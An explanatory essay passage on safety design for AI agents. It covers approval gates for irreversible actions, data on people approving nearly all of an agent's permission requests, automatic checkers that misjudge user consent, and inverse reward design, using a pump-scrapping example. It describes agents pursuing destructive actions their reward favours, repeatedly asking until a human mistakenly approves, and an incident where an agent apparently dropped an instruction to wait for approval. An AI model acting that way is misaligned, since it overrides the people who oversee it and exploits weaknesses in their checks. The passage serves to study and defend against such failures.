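Requiring approval for irreversible acts can stop destruction that the reward still encourages. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which a program blocks dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person, based on whether the actions can be undone and how much damage they could do. *Magentic-UI* (2025), a system for supervising agents, uses a language model to decide which actions need approval. The model is instructed to require approval if an action could cause irreversible changes or would take complex steps to undo, or if the model is unsure.

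Too many permission requests make people careless. Anthropic reports that users approved 97% of its coding agent's requests. In a study for the company, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and each saw one request that had been replaced by a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% rejected it, with the share falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been less careful because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic published the figures to support making the checker the default.

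Users were more careful with larger decisions and rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. A request to scrap a pump would be more like a plan than a routine command because it would be rare and important, so a plant manager might examine it properly.

But requiring approval doesn't remove the incentive to destroy the pump, and an agent may keep asking. If a manager wrongly approved 5% of requests and each decision were independent, an agent that asked 50 times would have a 92% chance of getting approval at least once. Anthropic's system limits repeated requests by stopping the agent and turning to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. If the reward also makes scrapping the pump worse than guarding it, the agent has no reason to keep asking.

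The approval rule should also be built into the software, not just given to the agent as an instruction. In the email incident, the safety director had told the agent to wait for her approval. She believes the agent lost this instruction when it summarized their conversation to save space.

Automatic checkers have trouble recognizing consent. An early version of Anthropic's checker missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorized by the user. A request to "clean up" some work, for example, doesn't give permission to overwrite its history. People and checkers can only refuse actions, so an agent can still lose the fragile pump through neglect.

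### Treating the reward as evidence

The agent could also be uncertain about what its designer wants. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that an agent should treat the reward it receives as evidence of the designer's true aim, and should interpret it in light of the environment the designer had in mind. They assume that

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return)

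Here the true return is how well the behaviour produced by the written reward would serve the true aim in the training environment, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The agent combines this model of the designer with its prior beliefs to estimate how likely each possible true reward is.

Suppose the designer imagined an environment where the agent could only neglect or guard the pump. The agent would behave the same there whether or not the reward included a penalty of 0.5 per step for a missing pump, so it can't tell from the written reward which version the designer meant. If scrapping later becomes possible, a cautious agent can compare the worst case for each choice. Scrapping could total −12, while guarding totals −6 with or without the penalty. The agent therefore guards the pump, even though nobody told it that a missing pump was bad.

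Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a grid where a robot had to reach a target. The training maps contained dirt and grass, and the test maps also had lava, which the designer had forgotten to penalize. A robot that took the reward literally often drove through the lava, while one that inferred the designer's aim and planned for the worst case mostly avoided it. Avoiding lava was much harder when the robot first had to classify each square as a familiar type of ground, because it could mistake lava for the target.

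The same caution makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. An agent in the plant might refuse to dismantle the solvent tank because no training environment included that action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that agents will need to ask the designer follow-up questions. This would fit well with an approval rule, since the agent would need to ask only when the plausible rewards imply different actions.

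The method can also give a missing asset a value of zero again. In these experiments, a state's reward is a weighted sum of its features, such as the type of ground. If wear and risk are the pump's only features, both are zero when there is no pump, so the total is zero whatever the weights. Scrapping the pump then looks like the only choice whose reward is certain, and an agent that plans for the worst case may prefer it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss this problem in general terms and suggest measuring rewards from a reference point. In their tests, the average features seen in training worked best as that point. The designer could also add a feature for the pump's absence.

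Finally, the agent must be right about which situations the designer considered. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, still assumes that the written reward leads to nearly ideal behaviour in the training environment. If the designer overlooked that the agent could scrap the pump in that environment, the agent would take the reward as evidence that the designer wanted the pump scrapped.
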